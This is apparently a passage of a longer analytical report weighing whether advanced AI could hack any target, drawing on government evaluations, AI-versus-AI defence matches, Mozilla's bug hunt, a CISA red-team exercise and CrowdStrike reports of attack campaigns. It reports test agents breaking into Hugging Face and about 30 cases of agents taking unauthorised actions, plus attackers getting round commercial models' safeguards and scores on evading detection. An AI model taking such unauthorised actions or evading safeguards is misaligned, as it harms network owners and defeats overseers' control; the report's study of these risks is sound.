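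Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He did not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may do better with more money, better tools or human help.

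### Targets that still held

The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Irregular and AISI may well mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of a company network, but some of its protections were switched off and nobody was on duty.

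On Irregular's short exercises, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%. At evading detection, it scored 52%, against Sol's 51%. One set of exercises is not enough to establish a general pattern, but if the pattern is general, the models are getting much better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, and tests without a security team will overestimate their progress.

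The failures against hardened targets don't establish a ceiling on what AI can hack. Sol also failed completely on Zero Energy, and that would have looked like a ceiling to anyone who stopped testing then. To establish a ceiling, we would have to attack the same target with several generations of models and see no improvement while they improved at everything else. A proof that the target has no flaws of a given kind would be stronger evidence still.

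The AI companies' definitions also require less than the ability to hack anything. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and in September 2026 it classed Astra as Critical. A model that can break into many such systems is extremely dangerous, but it might still be unable to break into the one system it needs.

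### The same AI on both sides

Hardly any of these results come from a contest between equals. The clearest exception is an experiment in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on the hacking-practice site Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams defended identical vulnerable machines while attacking each other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's address.

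| What counted as success | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: the same, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defending agents did significantly better than attackers when they only had to fix something. When they also had to keep services running, neither side did significantly better. The defending agents often broke the service by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. Chismon says this kind of accident slows human defenders down.

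With so few matches, the data are consistent with attackers succeeding anywhere from about 22 percentage points more often than defenders who kept services running to about 14 points less often. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that attack and defence were equally easy. The rates also measure different tasks, and fixing a flaw may be much easier or harder than exploiting one.

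The strictest definition of defence counts a team that fixed nothing as a failure even if nobody broke into its machine, though the machine's owner would care that nobody did. Attackers got into only 13 of the 46 machines. In a few of the other 33 cases, Balassone and colleagues couldn't tell whether a good defence or a poor attack was responsible.

Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. People had to step in when the agents got stuck. Fifteen minutes was also too short for many attacks, since Astra needed many hours to get through Zero Energy. So the experiment shows that attackers had no overwhelming advantage at one low level of skill. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that the balance can reverse as both sides improve, the experiment can't show who would win between two much stronger AIs.

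Attackers and defenders may not be equally skilled even if they use the same model. SecurityBrief US reports on a benchmark by Simbian, a security company, that tests whether models can detect attacks in records from real systems. Leading models fell well short of being able to defend systems on their own. Simbian has an interest in AI-led security work, which is a reason for some caution about its benchmark. But the finding fits the other results, since detecting intruders is a different skill from finding flaws, and the agents in the 2025 contest barely needed to detect intruders.

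A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that when both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to wherever people can still contribute something that AI can't, such as rare expertise, attacks on physical equipment or insiders. On this view, comparing the two sides' AIs would capture only part of a real conflict.

### Flaws that defenders found first

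Mythos has also helped defenders. Mozilla used it to search the code of its Firefox browser, found 271 flaws and fixed them. This supports the security pessimists' view of existing software, because people had examined Firefox for years and missed these flaws. Schneier is more hopeful, arguing that fixed flaws are gone for good.

We can't tell from either lesson how many flaws remain, which is what matters for a ceiling. A second, independent search would help us estimate that number. If it found 100 flaws and 90 were already on Mozilla's list, we could infer that the first search had caught about 90% of the total, missing about 30 of roughly 300 flaws in Firefox. If only ten were on the list, the first search had probably caught about a tenth and missed some 2,400. The estimate of remaining flaws would be too low if both searches tended to notice the same obvious ones, so the best second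 searcher would be a much more capable model than Mythos.

Mozilla also had an advantage that defenders won't always have. Because Anthropic withheld Mythos, Mozilla could use it before most attackers had anything comparable. The capability gap favoured the defender in this case, so the result, like that of The Last Ones, doesn't show how evenly matched sides would fare.

How long such a head start lasts depends partly on how soon others can download similar AI. In tests in 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability. Later tests showed a smaller lag, which Haigh puts at 4 to 6 months. He expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. If the horizon of the best models keeps doubling about every 4.7 months, a defender with early access is only about one doubling ahead of the public. AISI warns that its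 figures do not show whether downloadable models will make a jump as large as Mythos did.

AISI has also tried the models as defenders. For two weeks its staff used several of them to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. This shows that current AI is useful to a defender who has staff to check its findings, but not how much safer the platform became. Measuring that would require the same attempt to break in before and after the fixes.

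### Attacks outside the laboratory

Human testers already get into poorly protected networks without AI's help. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described an exercise in which its testers used the same methods to attack two organisations at the same time, one that provided government services and one that ran a water system. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the testers took control of the whole Windows domain in both and reached the most sensitive systems. At one, staff noticed the first attack and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

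Both organisations faced the same attackers, so the difference in response came from the defenders. But the first organisation's prompt response did not protect it, and two organisations are too few to establish a general rule. For the claim that advanced AI can hack anything, the exercise is mainly useful as a baseline. People could already break into a company with default passwords and badly configured certificates, as one of these organisations had, so an AI that does the same has not exceeded human ability.

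Evidence of actual attacks is harder to interpret. In February 2026 CrowdStrike, a large security company, said that attacks using AI had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). That figure depends on what CrowdStrike counts as using AI, since a criminal who asks a chatbot to improve an email could qualify. In September, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days, but late that month Martin found record numbers of patches and no comparable rise in attacks.

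In October CrowdStrike described four campaigns in which attackers let AI agents make decisions and run commands. The fullest accounts are *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, and *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, from the Belarusian outlet kv.by. One attacker broke into at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina, using one agent to choose each step from a prepared plan and another to carry it out. An attacker in Indonesia with little technical knowledge gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 819 ready-made sets of instructions, mostly from public websites. This attacker sometimes had to push the model to continue, but still got into several government domains. A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage attack with a single command and stole customer data from an American software company. All four bypassed the safeguards of commercial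 models.

These campaigns took place between May and August, when no rise in attacks was visible, so they don't show that attacks rose after Martin's report. CrowdStrike learned the details because the attackers had left their tools in publicly accessible folders, so it probably saw the careless ones. More careful attackers may be using AI undetected. But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and reports may be rising partly because it is looking harder.

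CrowdStrike forecasts that low-skilled hackers will become much more dangerous within 12 months, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). The forecast is about how many capable attackers there will be and how much each can do. It would support Murphy and Stone's fear for badly defended organisations, but it would not make it more likely that AI could break into the best-defended ones. In a press release for a new product, CrowdStrike (2026) also describes an agent that used a single flaw to gain control of a group of servers and copy 726 databases without a human operating it. The automation is impressive, but the amount of data exposed by one flaw also suggests weak internal barriers.

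AI can also attack without a criminal's instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 cases, disclosed by four AI companies between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. Such cases weaken the hope that developers can keep capable AIs away from other people's networks. They are evidence about whether an AI will be free to attack, which the argument from superhuman capability usually assumes.

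### What a settled balance would change

Suppose researchers settled the present-day balance between attackers and defenders by running thousands of matches between copies of the same AI on realistic networks, with equal budgets and human staff on both sides. Suppose either attackers or defenders consistently won four matches in five.

We can use a simple formula to estimate how much this would matter to different people. Suppose the odds of a break-in are the odds when attacker and defender are equally capable, multiplied by the ratio of the attacker's capability to the defender's. If attackers win four in five matches against equally capable defenders, their odds are 4 to 1. An attacker three times as capable as the defender would then have odds of 12 to 1, or about a 92% chance of breaking in. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how the odds change with capability.

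Ana expects superhuman AI and infers that it could hack anything. She imagines an attacker a thousand times as capable as its opponents. Ben judges by how organisations defend themselves today. He thinks a typical attacker has a threefold advantage because most organisations put so little into defence. Dina expects defenders' AI to keep pace with attackers' AI, so she assumes no gap.

| | Attacker's advantage in capability | Chance of a break-in if defenders win 4 in 5 between equals | Chance if attackers win 4 in 5 |
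|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 times | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| Ben | 3 times | 43% | 92% |
| Dina | None | 20% | 80% |

Ana's conclusion hardly depends on the result, but the result would affect her view of when the danger begins. For a 90% chance of breaking in, an attacker needs to be 36 times as capable as the defender if defence is favoured, but only a little more than twice as capable if attack is favoured. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could reasonably care a great deal about that difference, because it might mean years to prepare.

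A ceiling on attackers' success, which the formula leaves out, could change Ana's conclusion. Whether a few important targets keep resisting as attackers improve therefore matters more to her question than who wins when attacker and defender are evenly matched. Testing later models against Irregular's hardened targets would be a good first step.

Dina has the most to learn from the matches, but less than the table suggests, because they test present AIs and her forecast is about future ones. Schneier, who expects something similar, already thinks attackers have the advantage for now, so a win for attackers today would fit his view. Dina should worry if researchers repeated the matches with each new generation of models and defenders did not improve. If defenders won today's matches, she could be more confident that there would be no dangerous period before AI made software safe.

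Dina's optimism also depends on attacker and defender being equally capable, which the matches can't test. If her attacker had a tenfold advantage, its chance of a break-in would rise from 20% to 71%, even if defence is favoured. An attacker with the best model would have an advantage over a defender with last year's, so the figures on how far downloadable models trail the best ones, and on whether defenders get early access to the best ones, may matter more to Dina than any test of attack against defence.

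If defenders won, Ben would conclude that the problem is too little effort rather than the nature of software. He would still expect many break-ins, since most organisations would go on spending too little, but he would know that spending more could work. If attackers won, he would have to doubt whether even well-run organisations could protect themselves, and he might recommend taking more systems offline. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not, and Ben would want to know which group each important system is in.

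Ben learns more than Ana from field evidence such as the CISA exercise and the four campaigns, because it concerns the organisations he is thinking about. He also has less reason than she does to generalise from it. He can infer little from current practice in hospitals and water companies about systems whose owners spend heavily on protecting them, or about an AI that attacks in ways no human has tried.

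### Hacking results as evidence of superhuman AI

Hacking tests could still change Ana's mind a good deal, since they also bear on how likely broadly superhuman AI is.

METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, has data on software tasks that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months. Hacking and programming need many of the same skills, so the similar rates aren't surprising, but they suggest that hacking ability is growing as part of a wider improvement rather than on its own.

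The more a result surprises Ana, the more it should change her view. If she gives superhuman AI a probability of 0.5, a test result that is twice as likely in a world heading for superhuman AI as in one that isn't should raise her probability to 0.67. A result that is only 10% more likely should raise it to about 0.52. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends, not a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast, which proved roughly right, that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. Someone who had relied on the first trend should barely change their view, while someone who had relied on AISI's should now expect faster progress.

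Hacking results may also be a poor guide to AI's other abilities. An exploit either works or it doesn't, as Chismon stresses, and developers can train an AI much more easily on tasks with a clear test of success. AI might therefore become superhuman at hacking long before it matches people at running a company or planning a war, or without ever doing so. In that case Ana would be wrong to treat a hacking record as typical of AI's abilities in general. She could still worry about a narrow AI that hacks brilliantly, as Barten and Martin describe, but her worry would no longer depend on AI being superhuman at nearly everything.

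In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Good researchers in almost any field work this way, so this result should raise Ana's probability of broadly superhuman AI more than another high score at finding known kinds of flaw would.
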